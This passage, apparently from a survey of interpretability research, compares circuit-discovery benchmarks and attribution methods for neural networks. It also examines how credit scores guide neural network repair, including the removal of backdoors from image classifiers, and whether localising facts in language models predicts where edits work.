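*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. Program steps that change the value at each position become MLP blocks, and steps that average values over selected positions become attention heads. One example program computes the fraction of letters so far that are "x" at each position in a text. An MLP block writes 1 at each "x" and 0 elsewhere, and an attention head then averages these numbers. For "xacx" the results are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. Because attention and MLP layers have to alternate, the compiled model also has one attention layer and one MLP layer that do nothing, and a sound method should give them no credit.

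Compiled models look very different from trained ones. Most of their weights and activations are zero, and each variable in the program has its own directions in the residual stream. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, made more realistic models by training new transformers to contain the compiled circuits. They assigned each step of the program to a component of the new transformer. During training, they replaced a step's value in both models with its value on another input, and rewarded the new model for matching the compiled model's output.

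With this method, components outside the circuit could still affect the output. Gupta and colleagues therefore also swapped the activations of those components and penalized any change in the output. Their collection has 86 models, 85 based on programs and one on a simplified circuit for the task with John and Mary.

Gupta and colleagues scored each method by how often it ranked a connection inside the circuit above one outside it. A perfect method scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. On 16 of the models, an automated search that ablates connections one after another did best, and EAP-IG, which averages gradients over blends of two prompts, was statistically indistinguishable from it. Plain edge attribution patching (EAP) did poorly, possibly because training the models until they followed the circuit perfectly left very small gradients.

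When we plant a circuit in a network, we know which components belong to it, but not how much credit each one deserves. Suppose we add a fourth neuron to the three-neuron network, with no connection to the output. Ignoring signs, removing one neuron at a time gives the four neurons scores of 0, 0, 1 and 0. If ties count as half, a circuit neuron outranks the useless one two thirds of the time. Shapley values (2/3, 2/3, 1/3 and 0) and direct contributions (1, 1, 1 and 0) both rank every circuit neuron above the useless one, even though they divide the credit differently.

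Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their models are very small and each runs only one algorithm. They argue that a method that fails on such easy cases won't be faithful on large models either. This doesn't necessarily follow, because plain EAP may have failed because of how they trained the models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) also mentions concerns that results on synthetic models may not transfer to naturally trained ones.

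### When the ablation creates the effect

The planted circuits also reveal a problem with zero ablation. When Gupta and colleagues replaced activations with their averages, only components inside the circuit affected the output. When they used zeros, some components outside it did too. Training had only ensured that swapping those components' activations between inputs made no difference. A component with a constant activation passes this test even if later layers depend on that constant, which zero ablation removes. Gupta and colleagues note that the result might also mean the planted circuits are not entirely correct.

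The same thing can happen in an ordinary language model. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) gave Qwen3-0.6B ten questions about capital cities, each with two possible answers, and selected 12 neurons per question based on the effect of setting them to zero. Zeroing all 12 reduced the right answer's lead over the wrong one by 27 percent, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The effects were additive and carried over to rephrased questions and to new ones.

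When Yavuz replaced these neurons' activations with those from other capital questions, the lead barely changed. The activations had a typical size of about 2.5 and varied by only about 0.1 from question to question, so they could hardly have carried information about a particular city. Comparing the neurons with random ones didn't reveal this, and by the usual standards they look like part of the mechanism for recalling capitals.

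### A benchmark on real models

Most researchers want to know how methods perform on ordinary models, where they can't check the answer directly. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which compares methods on the same models, prompts and measurements. Its circuit track uses GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. The tasks are choosing between the names John and Mary, adding and subtracting, answering multiple-choice questions about the colors of objects, and answering school science questions at two levels of difficulty. Not every model can do every task, which leaves twelve task-model pairs.

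A method ranks the components or connections of a model, and the evaluators keep the highest-ranked ones as the circuit. Everything else takes its activation from a second prompt, usually one with a different answer. The circuit's faithfulness is

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(whole model) − m(nothing)),

where m is the logit for the original prompt's answer minus the logit for the second prompt's answer, and "nothing" means that every component takes its activation from the second prompt. A circuit that does no better than this scores 0, and one that matches the whole model scores 1.

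A method might do well at one circuit size and badly at another, so the evaluators measure faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1 percent of the model to all of it. They plot faithfulness against size and calculate two areas. The area under the curve is the performance score, which is higher for methods that find components that help with the task. The area between the curve and a horizontal line at 1 is the distance score, which is 0 for a method whose circuits match the model at every size.

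The table shows some of the results Mueller and colleagues reported when they introduced the benchmark. Higher scores are better in the second column, which comes from a model they trained to contain a planted circuit for the John and Mary task. The other columns give distances, so lower is better.

| Method | Planted circuit | GPT-2 small, John and Mary | Qwen2.5, John and Mary | Qwen2.5, multiple choice |
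|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Patching each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| EAP-IG | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Mask learning | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 |

Patching each connection gives the exact effects that EAP approximates. It was the best method on GPT-2 small, but on Qwen2.5 it did much worse than EAP, EAP-IG and mask learning. On the planted circuit it did worse than a random ranking. Mueller and colleagues used fewer prompts for it because it is slow, which may partly explain the poor results. They also note that the effect of removing one connection can be a poor predictor of the effect of removing many together. Plain EAP did well on this planted circuit but poorly on Gupta and colleagues' models, so results from a single planted circuit are weak evidence about a method.

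The choice of replacement activations also made a large difference. On GPT-2 small, EAP had a distance score of 0.03 when it used activations from the second prompt, but 0.29 with average activations and 0.30 with constants optimized to do the least damage. The benchmark uses second prompts to test the circuits, which favors methods that do the same. On the planted circuit, averages and optimized constants did slightly better than second prompts.

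Newer methods have overtaken these. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which reports on a competition based on the benchmark, found that combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects helped. In September 2026, Matryoshka Attribution, a mask-learning method that learns one ranking for all circuit sizes, led the public leaderboard with an average performance score of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the next entrant. It beat the runner-up on every combination of model and task, by 46 to 343 percent.

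### What the performance score rewards

The performance score has no upper limit, because a circuit that leaves out components favoring the wrong answer can have a larger logit difference than the whole model. The circuits that Matryoshka Attribution found scored 5.6 when averaged over circuit sizes, which means they favored the right answer 5.6 times as strongly as the whole model did. They therefore can't be accurate copies of what the whole model does.

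The three-neuron network shows how the performance score can favor the less accurate ranking. With y as the metric and zero ablation, restoring the neurons in the order h1, h2, h3 takes faithfulness from 0 to 1, then 2, then back to 1. The area under this curve is about 1.17. In the order h1, h3, h2, faithfulness reaches 1 with the first neuron and stays there, but the area is only 0.83. The distance score favors the second order instead, with 0.17 compared to 0.5 for the first.

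Arora and colleagues, who developed Matryoshka Attribution, point out that very high faithfulness at some sizes can also make up for failures at others. Another flaw they identify is that large circuits dominate the area. Half of it comes from circuits containing 50 to 100 percent of the model, while circuits with up to 10 percent account for only a tenth of the horizontal axis, although researchers mostly want small circuits. A random order scores about 0.25 because its faithfulness stays near 0 until half the model is intact, then rises to 1 as the circuit grows to include everything. The triangle under that part of the curve has an area of ½ × 0.5 × 1 = 0.25.

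Arora and colleagues therefore propose another measure, called compactness. At each circuit size, they calculate the share of prompts on which the circuit ranks the original answer above the alternative, which can't exceed 1. They then average over sizes on a logarithmic scale, so the range from 0.1 to 1 percent of the model counts as much as the range from 10 to 100 percent. Matryoshka Attribution's lead is much less clear on this measure. Depending on the kind of component, it either beats integrated gradients or comes close behind, though it can overtake them when trained on small circuits more often.

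Another problem arises when a method scores components but the researcher wants to understand the connections between them. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* warns that a test can make a circuit look better than it is if it keeps all the connections between the chosen components, including ones the method never identified.

### Consistency and specificity

A circuit can pass these tests and still reveal little about a task, because it may change completely from one example to the next or be equally important for every other task. Li and Subramani tested for both problems in five models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. They used six tasks, including addition, logic puzzles and science questions, with 1,000 examples of each.

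An example's circuit was the 10 percent of components with the highest scores for that example. A task's circuit was the set of components that appeared in the circuits of at least half of the task's examples. Reuse was the share of an example's circuit that also belonged to the task's circuit. With EAP-IG, median reuse was 88.6 percent for attention heads and MLP blocks but 3.9 percent for individual MLP neurons. Relevance patching (RelP), which replaces gradients with rules for passing credit backwards, gave similar results of 78.4 and 4.5 percent.

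The shared neurons matter even though reuse is low. An example's circuit contained more than 20,000 neurons, so 3.9 percent is on the order of a thousand. On most tasks, removing the shared neurons did much more damage than removing the same number of random ones. With EAP-IG, removing a task's own neurons also lowered its accuracy by 29.4 percentage points more than removing other tasks' neurons did. The gap was only 0.7 points for whole heads and MLP blocks. However, removing the neuron circuit for the John and Mary task left its accuracy unchanged.

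Whole components are therefore consistent but not specific, and neurons are the reverse. Li and Subramani examined the 17 components that all six tasks shared in Llama 3.2 3B. Fourteen were MLP blocks and three were attention heads, one of which mostly attended to the marker that opens the text. If the lack of specificity arises because models reuse general-purpose parts, a better score wouldn't remove it. Either way, a researcher can't present such a circuit as the mechanism for one particular task.

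Even the consistency of whole components may depend on how similar the examples are. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) used EAP-IG to find separate circuits for variants of the same task, such as sentences about different subjects. It tested 136 pairs of variants in three models, and only 43 pairs had circuits that each also worked on the other variant.

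### Disagreement between methods

Li and Subramani also compared EAP-IG with RelP. On the same examples, the two methods' scores had an average rank correlation of only 0.36. The researchers measured the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of components the circuits share by the number that appear in either. The EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an overlap of 0.23, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. If the circuits are equal in size, they share about 37 percent of their components in the first case and 72 percent in the second. The choice of method therefore affected the circuit more than the choice of task did.

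Much of the disagreement seems to concern MLP blocks, which made up 93.5 and 98.5 percent of EAP-IG's circuits in the two Gemma models. Arora and colleagues similarly found that, on the benchmark, Matryoshka Attribution and the weaker gradient methods ranked attention heads in much the same way but ranked MLP blocks differently. The methods that did well on the benchmark mostly agreed, so at least some of the disagreement comes from errors in the weaker methods.

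### Several circuits for one behaviour

Methods might also disagree because a network contains more than one good circuit. In the three-neuron network with both early neurons at 1, h1 and h2 each give the right output alone. Of the eight possible subsets, five give an output of exactly 1. If we also test the other combinations of 0 and 1, only the full set of three matches the network's output every time. More varied tests can therefore rule out many circuits.

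Tests don't always leave just one explanation, though. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could test every possible circuit on all the input combinations. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly without the rest of the network. On average, they found 536 ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates.

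These counts include circuits that differ by a single connection, so 85 circuits aren't 85 unrelated explanations. But the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the network went from two to five neurons per hidden layer. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates. In part of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits. Choosing the smallest circuit didn't leave only one explanation in their experiments, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an explanation.

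Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for different sets of connections that could each do the John and Mary task. They trained a mask to find one set that worked with all other connections set to zero, then repeated the search with a penalty for reusing the same connections. The two sets had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, which is close to what chance would produce. GPT-2 gave the right name every time with either set. Chen and colleagues later found 20 such sets, and one set with only three connections.

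They conclude that models have no single mechanism for a task, and they criticize benchmarks that reward methods for finding one planted circuit or the smallest possible one. Their evidence shows that many sets of connections can do the task, but not that the intact model uses them all. A set only had to make the right name more probable than the wrong one, and a search over more than 32,000 connections can find many sets that do. When they removed the first set and kept everything else, accuracy fell to 46 percent, even though nearly all of the second set remained. The second set can therefore do the task alone but not alongside the rest of the damaged model. The search favored this outcome because it also looked for sets whose removal would ruin performance.

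Yavuz tested for alternatives without isolating a circuit, using two-step questions. One question, about the main character of *The Lion King*, had the answer "Scar" and the intermediate answer "Simba". For each question, Yavuz replaced the activations of 12 selected neurons with those from a simpler question whose answer was the intermediate one. In three small models, this made the intermediate answer more likely than the right one for 28 of 32 questions, while doing the same with 12 random neurons never did.

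With 12 neurons there are 4,096 subsets, few enough to test them all. In the Lion King example, as few as four neurons were enough in one model, while the other two needed at least seven or eight. For 17 of the 28 questions, two subsets with no neurons in common could each reverse the preference. This happened for 13 of the 15 questions where the right answer had a small lead, but only 4 of the 13 where the lead was larger. Yavuz chose the dividing line between small and larger leads after seeing some of the results, so this pattern needs another test. Activations from unrelated questions also removed most of the right answer's lead, so the neurons' effect came partly from general disruption.

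How much non-uniqueness matters depends on what the explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues note that an explanation can be good enough if it lets someone predict or control the network, even if other explanations would work equally well. If the goal is to learn how the network actually reached its answer, they suggest stricter tests, including a causal justification for every component the explanation leaves out.

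### An impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a more basic limit on some methods that score a model's inputs, or features. The theorem covers every method with two properties, completeness and linearity. Completeness means that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on a baseline, such as an all-black image. Linearity means that if the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then a feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, have both properties.

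Suppose a model has one input, x, which is now 1, with a baseline of 0. Completeness forces the score to be f(1) − f(0). Compare two models:

- Model A rises steadily from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and keeps rising.
- Model B rises to 1.5 at x = 0.5, then falls to 1 at x = 1 and keeps falling.

Both give x a score of 1. But a small increase in x raises model A's output and lowers model B's, so we can't tell from the score which will happen.

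The theorem generalizes this example under two assumptions. The baseline must include values outside the small range around x that we are asking about, and the class of possible models must be flexible enough, as neural networks usually are, to combine any behaviour inside that range with straight pieces outside it. Then, for any score and any local behaviour, some model in the class has both. If we use the scores to decide between two local behaviours, the guaranteed rates of correct answers for the two add up to at most 1, which guessing also achieves.

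This rules out a guarantee for all models, but the scores may still work on some. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also tested networks trained on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They used the scores to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether changing the feature would change the output much. Integrated gradients and SHAP were close to guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients and other local methods sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on images. In theory, a gradient is always reliable for small enough changes, because it doesn't depend on a distant baseline.

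The theorem is about inputs, but we can apply it to the neurons in one layer by treating their activations as the inputs and the later layers as the model. Those layers must then be flexible enough to meet the second assumption. Applying the theorem to components in different layers is less straightforward, because a later component such as h3 can't vary independently of the earlier ones.

A larger limitation is that the theorem concerns small changes, while researchers who study circuits usually want to know what happens when they remove a component. If there is only one component, completeness makes its score equal to the effect of removing it. With several components, the two can differ. For example, h1 has a Shapley value of 2/3, but removing it changes nothing. The theorem is therefore a strong reason not to treat Shapley values or integrated gradients as measures of sensitivity, but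 it doesn't directly show how well they predict the effects of ablation.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely, then choosing a method that answers it directly. For example, someone who wants to know whether a model responds to a watermark in an X-ray can change the watermark many times and observe the output. If the output can't change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect a dependence on ten pixels more than 90 percent of the time, with no false alarms.

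Arora and colleagues argue that Matryoshka Attribution, which the theorem doesn't cover, follows this advice because the researcher chooses a loss and the method learns the ranking that minimizes it. But *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proved that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once, since equally good models can rely on different features. Averaging over many models avoids the conflict only by leaving the features within a correlated group unranked.

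A method that directly optimizes a loss is also only as good as that loss. On the benchmark, Arora and colleagues trained their method to maximize the same logit difference that the performance score measures. Its lead shows that the approach works when the training goal matches the test. Finding which components to change in a faulty network would require a different loss and a different test.

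## Using credit to find and repair faults

*Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) lists several problems with retraining a network on better data to correct a particular kind of mistake. Retraining can take days or weeks, the original data may be private or lost, and the new network may make mistakes that the old one didn't. Fine-tuning, which means training the network a little more on a small set that includes the inputs it got wrong, is faster, but the network may lose some of what it had learned.

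A repair should remove the fault, preserve accuracy and change the network as little as possible. If f is the original network and f′ the repaired one, the first two goals are

fault(f′) ≤ τ and accuracy(f′) ≥ accuracy(f) − ε,

where τ is the amount of misbehaviour we can tolerate and ε is the accuracy we are willing to lose. We can measure the size of the change by adding up the changes to all the weights, or by taking the largest one. Ideally, the repair also corrects similar inputs that nobody tested.

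Even a small network has thousands of weights, and searching for new values for all of them is slow. Most repair methods therefore begin with fault localisation, which uses a credit score to select the components most responsible for the fault.

The three-neuron network shows why this can go wrong. Suppose its output y should be 0 when h1 and h2 are both 1, but its outputs are otherwise correct. Single removals give neither neuron any credit for the faulty output, yet we have to remove both to bring y to 0. Then y is also 0 when only one of them is active and it should be 1.

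A better repair is to double the weight on h3:

y = h1 + h2 − 2 × h3.

Now y is 0 when both early neurons are 1, and still 1 when only one of them is. Direct contributions, single removals and Shapley values all give h3 negative credit, because it was already reducing the faulty output. None of these scores would identify h3 as a source of the fault, even though it is the best place for the repair.

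### Repair by removal

The simplest repairs delete components. Ghorbani and Zou estimated Shapley values for the filters of image networks, including one that classified faces by gender and was much less accurate for black women than for other groups. They scored its filters by their contribution to accuracy on a more balanced set of faces. Removing the filters with the most negative scores raised accuracy for black women from about 55 to 82 percent.

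In another experiment, researchers removed the filters in Inception-v3 that most helped an attacker's tiny changes to pictures fool the network. The attack almost stopped working, but accuracy on ordinary pictures fell from 74 to 67 percent. An attacker who designs new changes for the repaired network might still succeed.

Shah and colleagues developed a similar method, COAR-Edit, from their regression scores. The user supplies examples on which the network's behavior should change and others on which it should stay the same. COAR-Edit then ablates the components whose scores differ most between the two sets. In a ResNet-50 that classified celebrity photographs by hair color, ablating 26 of 22,720 filters raised accuracy on the worst-performing group from 47 to 85 percent.

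They also repaired a network with a backdoor, a hidden rule that an attacker plants by tampering with the training data. The network gives the attacker's chosen answer when a picture contains a small mark called a trigger. Ablating 25 of the network's 2,306 filters raised accuracy on pictures with the trigger from 37 to 83 percent.

These repairs don't involve a search for new weights after scoring, so their success depends directly on the scores. That makes them better evidence for the scores than most repairs are. In the three-neuron network, Shapley values correctly identify h1 and h2 as the pair to remove. But the better repair requires strengthening h3, which removal can't do.

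### Searching for new weights

*Search Based Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sohn, Kang and Yoo, 2019) introduced Arachne, which changes weights instead of deleting components. Arachne scores only the weights leading into the last layer and gives each one two scores. The first is the derivative of the loss on the faulty inputs with respect to the weight. The second is the weight multiplied by the activation that enters it, which measures how much the weight contributes to the output. Arachne takes the 20 weights per faulty input with the largest derivatives and keeps those that no other candidate beats on both scores.

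The program then uses particle swarm optimisation to find new values. It starts with 100 candidate repairs and repeatedly moves each one towards its own best values so far and the best values of any candidate. A candidate does well if it corrects the network's answers on faulty inputs and preserves its answers on 200 inputs that the network already classified correctly.

Sohn and colleagues tested Arachne on three image networks that they had deliberately undertrained. Arachne corrected a single misclassified picture in 20, 63 and 37 percent of runs on the three networks, while changing randomly chosen weights never worked. The comparison wasn't quite fair, because the random baseline apparently changed only one weight per faulty picture, while Arachne could change several.

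Repairing one fault can also worsen another. When Sohn and colleagues repaired a network that often mistook cats for dogs, this mistake became 27.5 percent less common on the training pictures and 21.3 percent less common on new ones, but the network misclassified more dogs.

For one common mistake, retraining on the same few pictures that Arachne used corrected 75 percent of the targeted pictures, while Arachne corrected 44 percent. But retraining usually broke at least one of the 200 correct answers. It corrected something without breaking any of them in only 20 percent of runs, compared with 80 percent for Arachne.

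A fault need not originate in the last layer, so Sun, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Causality-Based Neural Network Repair*, score the hidden neurons throughout a network. Their method, CARE, holds one neuron's activation at a fixed value β, runs the network on many inputs and averages the misbehaviour:

credit of a neuron = average misbehaviour when its activation is β.

CARE selects the top 10 percent of neurons and adjusts their weights with particle swarm optimisation. The search minimises

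(1 − α) × misbehaviour + α × (1 − accuracy),

where a larger α gives more importance to accuracy.

One network predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, and the probability of a favorable prediction differed by 1.3 percentage points between women and men. CARE reduced the gap to 0.7 points by adjusting 13 neurons, but accuracy fell from 88 to 86 percent. In three image networks with backdoors, CARE cut the attack's success rate from over 98 percent to under 1 percent and hardly affected accuracy.

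These results show that the neurons CARE selects are good enough places to make a repair. They are weaker evidence that those neurons caused the fault. CARE scores neurons by changing them one at a time, so it can miss redundant causes such as h1 and h2.

NNrepair, from Usman, Gopinath and colleagues (2021), in *NNrepair*, uses a constraint solver instead of a trial-and-error search. It works on one layer at a time:

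1. It learns which neurons are usually on or off when the network correctly recognises each class.
2. For a misclassified input, it marks the neurons that depart from the pattern for the correct class.
3. It scores each connection into these neurons by the average size of weight × activation on faulty inputs minus the same average on correct ones.
4. It adds an unknown change to each of the highest-scoring weights and asks the solver for values that correct the faulty inputs and preserve the others.

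In a small worked example, changing one weight from −1.5 to −1.9 switches off a neuron that should have been off and corrects the answer. To keep the constraints manageable, NNrepair solves them separately for each class and combines the resulting networks. For the last layer, it uses the correct answers as constraints instead of on-off patterns.

Usman and colleagues report that NNrepair raised accuracy by up to 45.56 percentage points on data that an attacker had poisoned and 10.40 points on adversarial inputs, which contain tiny changes designed to fool the network. On ordinary data the gain was only 0.2 points. When Sun, Sun and colleagues tested NNrepair and CARE against backdoors in two image networks, CARE reduced the attack's success by 99.9 percent on average, compared with 19.3 percent for NNrepair. Sun, Sun and colleagues suggest that repairing a single layer isn't enough when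 the fault extends over several.

### SHARPEN

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a more recent method, SHARPEN, in *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization*. It is designed to repair backdoors, vulnerability to adversarial inputs, and unfairness. It uses Deep SHAP, which approximates Shapley values in one backward pass by comparing a network's activations with those on reference inputs.

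In the backdoor example, SHARPEN calculates each neuron's Deep SHAP value in the faulty network and in a clean one, on the same picture with the trigger. The neuron's score is the size of the difference:

neuron score = |value in faulty network − value in clean network|.

SHARPEN scores each layer by averaging its neurons' scores. It picks the highest-scoring layers, then the highest-scoring neurons within them. In a convolutional layer, it can also select individual weights of a filter by multiplying each weight by its input. For example, a weight of 0.73 with an input of 1.62 contributes about 1.18, and SHARPEN would select it if few other weights contributed as much.

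The clean network in this example is a copy from before the attack. Someone who has downloaded a network with a backdoor may not have such a copy, and anyone who has one could use it instead of repairing the faulty network. The researchers planted the backdoor by training the clean network for ten more rounds, so some of the differences between the two networks may be harmless.

SHARPEN changes the selected neurons using an evolutionary search called CMA-ES. The search draws random sets of changes from a bell-shaped distribution, tests them, and moves the distribution towards the ones that worked best. It also learns which weights should change together, for example when raising one weight helps only if another is lowered. The search minimises a weighted sum of four terms: the remaining fault, the loss of accuracy, how far activations on faulty inputs are from normal ones, and the size of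 the changes.

The search works best with a limited number of neurons. In a test on one backdoor, repairs improved as SHARPEN selected more neurons, up to 20, and then got worse. Smaller selections left out neurons that the repair needed, and larger ones made the search harder.

Sun, Chen and colleagues report that SHARPEN beat the best alternatives by up to 10.56 percent on backdoors, 5.78 percent on adversarial inputs and 11.82 percent on unfairness. These figures are gaps in a combined score, not reductions in faults:

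score = percentage change in accuracy − percentage change in the fault.

In the fairness tests, for example, SHARPEN reduced unfairness by 78.05 percent and accuracy by 1.84 percent on average, for a score of 76.21. The next best method reduced them by 68.36 and 3.97 percent, for a score of 64.39, which is 11.82 lower. The figure for backdoors comes from the network where SHARPEN had its largest lead. Its leads on the other two were 4.62 and 3.48.

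A combined score can also hide a poor trade-off. SHARPEN almost eliminated one of the backdoors in VGG16, an image network, but accuracy fell by 11.3 percent. SHARPEN was clearly faster than the other methods, taking 80 seconds on average to remove a backdoor, compared with 486 for the next fastest and almost four hours for CARE.

Sun, Chen and colleagues also tested whether the localisation made a difference by running the same search on the highest-scoring neurons, the lowest-scoring neurons and randomly chosen neurons. The table shows the percentage by which each repair reduced the fault.

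| Fault | Highest-scoring neurons | Random neurons | Lowest-scoring neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | 99.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Adversarial inputs | 95.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Racial unfairness | 90.8 | 36.4 | 16.7 |

This is much better evidence for localisation than a successful repair alone, because it shows the same search mostly fails elsewhere. A second search method also repaired unfairness when it started from the neurons SHARPEN had selected, so the scores are useful for more than one kind of search.

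### Repairs with a guarantee

When a search for a repair fails, we don't know whether no repair exists or the search missed it. In *Minimal Modifications of Deep Neural Networks using Verification*, Goldberger, Adi and colleagues (2020) solve this problem for changes to a single layer. They hold the faulty inputs constant and treat the changes to the layer's weights as unknowns. A verification program checks whether any change within a given size limit would produce the required answers. If one exists, they try a smaller limit, and if none exists, they try a larger one. Repeating this finds the smallest change to that layer that works, within a small tolerance.

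The guarantee takes a lot of computation. According to Sotoudeh and Thakur, the method could correct an aircraft collision-avoidance network on only three inputs after running for days. Refaeli and Katz (2021), in *Minimal Multi-Layer Modifications of Deep Neural Networks*, extend the approach to changes in several layers.

Repairing the last layer is much easier if its output is a plain weighted sum. In the three-neuron network, the output is y = a × h1 + b × h2 + c × h3, where a, b and c are the final weights. Keeping the correct outputs when only one early neuron is active requires a = 1 and b = 1. Correcting the output when both are active requires a + b + c = 0. The only solution is c = −2, which is the same repair as before, but found without credit scores. With more weights and less exact requirements, a linear program finds the smallest change that satisfies all of them.

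Earlier layers are harder to repair, because changing a weight can switch later neurons on or off, so the output no longer changes in proportion to the weight. Sotoudeh and Thakur avoid this by making two copies of the network. The first copy stays fixed and determines which neurons are on. The second calculates the output using those on-off states, and only its weights change. The output then depends linearly on the weights of any one layer, and a linear program either finds the smallest repair in that layer or proves that none exists. The repaired network has to keep both copies.

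They tested this on SqueezeNet, which was 93.6 percent accurate on nine classes of ordinary pictures but only 18.6 percent accurate on 752 unusually difficult ones. When they required correct answers on 100, 200 or 400 of the difficult pictures, they found a repair in all ten layers they tried. When they required correct answers on all 752, they found a repair in seven of the ten layers and proved that two others had none. The program ran out of time on the last layer.

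Repairing the best layer to correct all 752 pictures lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by 5.3 percentage points, compared with 13 to 15 points for fine-tuning. Repairing a later layer usually lowered accuracy less. The exception was a three-layer network for handwritten digits, repaired to recognise foggy pictures. Changing its second layer lowered accuracy by 2.4 points and changing its last layer lowered it by 5.9, though changing the last layer gave slightly better results on new foggy pictures. In the collision-avoidance network, only repairing the last layer could satisfy the requirements.

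These methods need less localisation than the others because they can consider every weight in a layer at once. The user still has to choose a layer, but can try them all and keep the repair that does the least damage. In SqueezeNet, the same fault could be repaired in any of the ten layers, so a successful repair doesn't show that the fault was in the repaired layer.

### Where facts are and where edits work

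Researchers who edit facts in language models came to disagree about how credit relates to repair. Causal tracing, which Meng and colleagues introduced, is a common way to find where a model stores a fact. In one example, the experimenter takes the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of" and adds random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", which lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 92 percent to 0.1 percent. The experimenter then restores the original activations of a few neighbouring MLP layers, as in activation patching. The tracing effect is the share of the lost probability that this recovers.

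Meng and colleagues found the largest average effects in fairly early layers, so they designed their editing method, ROME, to change an MLP layer there. ROME worked well, which seemed to confirm that the facts were in those layers.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether tracing predicted where an edit would work for each fact. They used GPT-J, a language model with 28 layers, and 652 facts that it completed correctly. For each fact, they measured the tracing effect at several layers, then used ROME to edit the same layers so that the model would give a false answer. They measured edit success as the increase in the false answer's probability divided by the largest possible increase.

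At layer 6, where ROME normally makes its edits, facts with a larger tracing effect were slightly harder to edit, with a correlation of −0.13. At most other layers, the correlation was near zero. The edited layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variance in edit success. The tracing effect alone explained 1.6 percent, and adding it to the layer raised the total to only 94.8 percent.

The 94.7 percent figure is less impressive than it looks because ROME's average success was above 96 percent at every layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. In these tests, the layer explained only 58.5 percent of the variance on average, which left more for tracing to explain, yet tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

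The link was clearest when the edit resembled tracing as closely as possible, which meant training the model to give the right answer to a prompt with noise. Even then, tracing added only about 3 points, and always editing the same early-to-middle layer worked better than using the tracing results to choose a layer.

A possible explanation is that each layer adds to the residual stream, so an edit in one layer can override information from several others. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact, and that some happen to do so. They don't conclude that tracing is wrong or useless. Tracing shows where the model carries information about a fact, while editing shows where a change can alter the answer. Tracing also helped show that activations at the last word of the subject ("Needle" in the example) are important, and ROME does work better there than at other words.

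These results come from short factual prompts and models with at most 6 billion parameters. The experiments compared whole layers, so they don't show that scores for single neurons are equally uninformative.

### Editing random components

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested the reverse inference, that a successful edit shows where a behavior is located. They repeated an earlier experiment on making a language model more truthful, using Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads. The earlier method trains a simple classifier on each head's output to distinguish true answers from false ones, then selects the 16 heads with the most accurate classifiers. As the model generates text, the method adds a vector to each selected head's output to move it towards that head's average output on true answers.

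At first, the results supported localisation. Editing the 16 selected heads improved the model's answers much more than editing 16 random heads, which often had no noticeable effect. Wang and Veitch suspected this was because the method uses the same activations to choose the heads and to calculate the edits. If a head's classifier is poor, its vector may be mostly noise, so the edit fails even if a better edit to the same head would work.

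They therefore trained the edits directly to make true answers more likely and false ones less likely, while restricting the changes to the chosen heads. Edits to the 16 selected heads now worked about as well as edits to all 1,024, but edits to randomly chosen heads often worked just as well. The researchers then tried 24 random heads one at a time. For five of them, editing that head alone matched the effect of editing every head, although none of the five had an accurate classifier.

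In the three-neuron network, with h1 and h2 both at 1, we can also bring y to 0 by changing any one neuron's activation. Setting h1 to −1 switches off h3 and gives −1 + 1 − 0 = 0, and setting h2 to −1 does the same. Setting h3 to 2 gives 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. Since all three edits work, we can't infer from an edit's success which neuron was responsible for the original output.

Wang and Veitch studied only one behaviour in one model. The selected heads also kept a small advantage when the researchers measured which of several given answers the model gave the highest probability, instead of what it wrote. But a single clear counterexample is enough to show that a successful edit doesn't by itself establish where a behaviour is located. Wang and Veitch cite a similar result from Makelov and colleagues, who found that patching part of an activation can change a model's behaviour through a pathway that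 is normally dormant.

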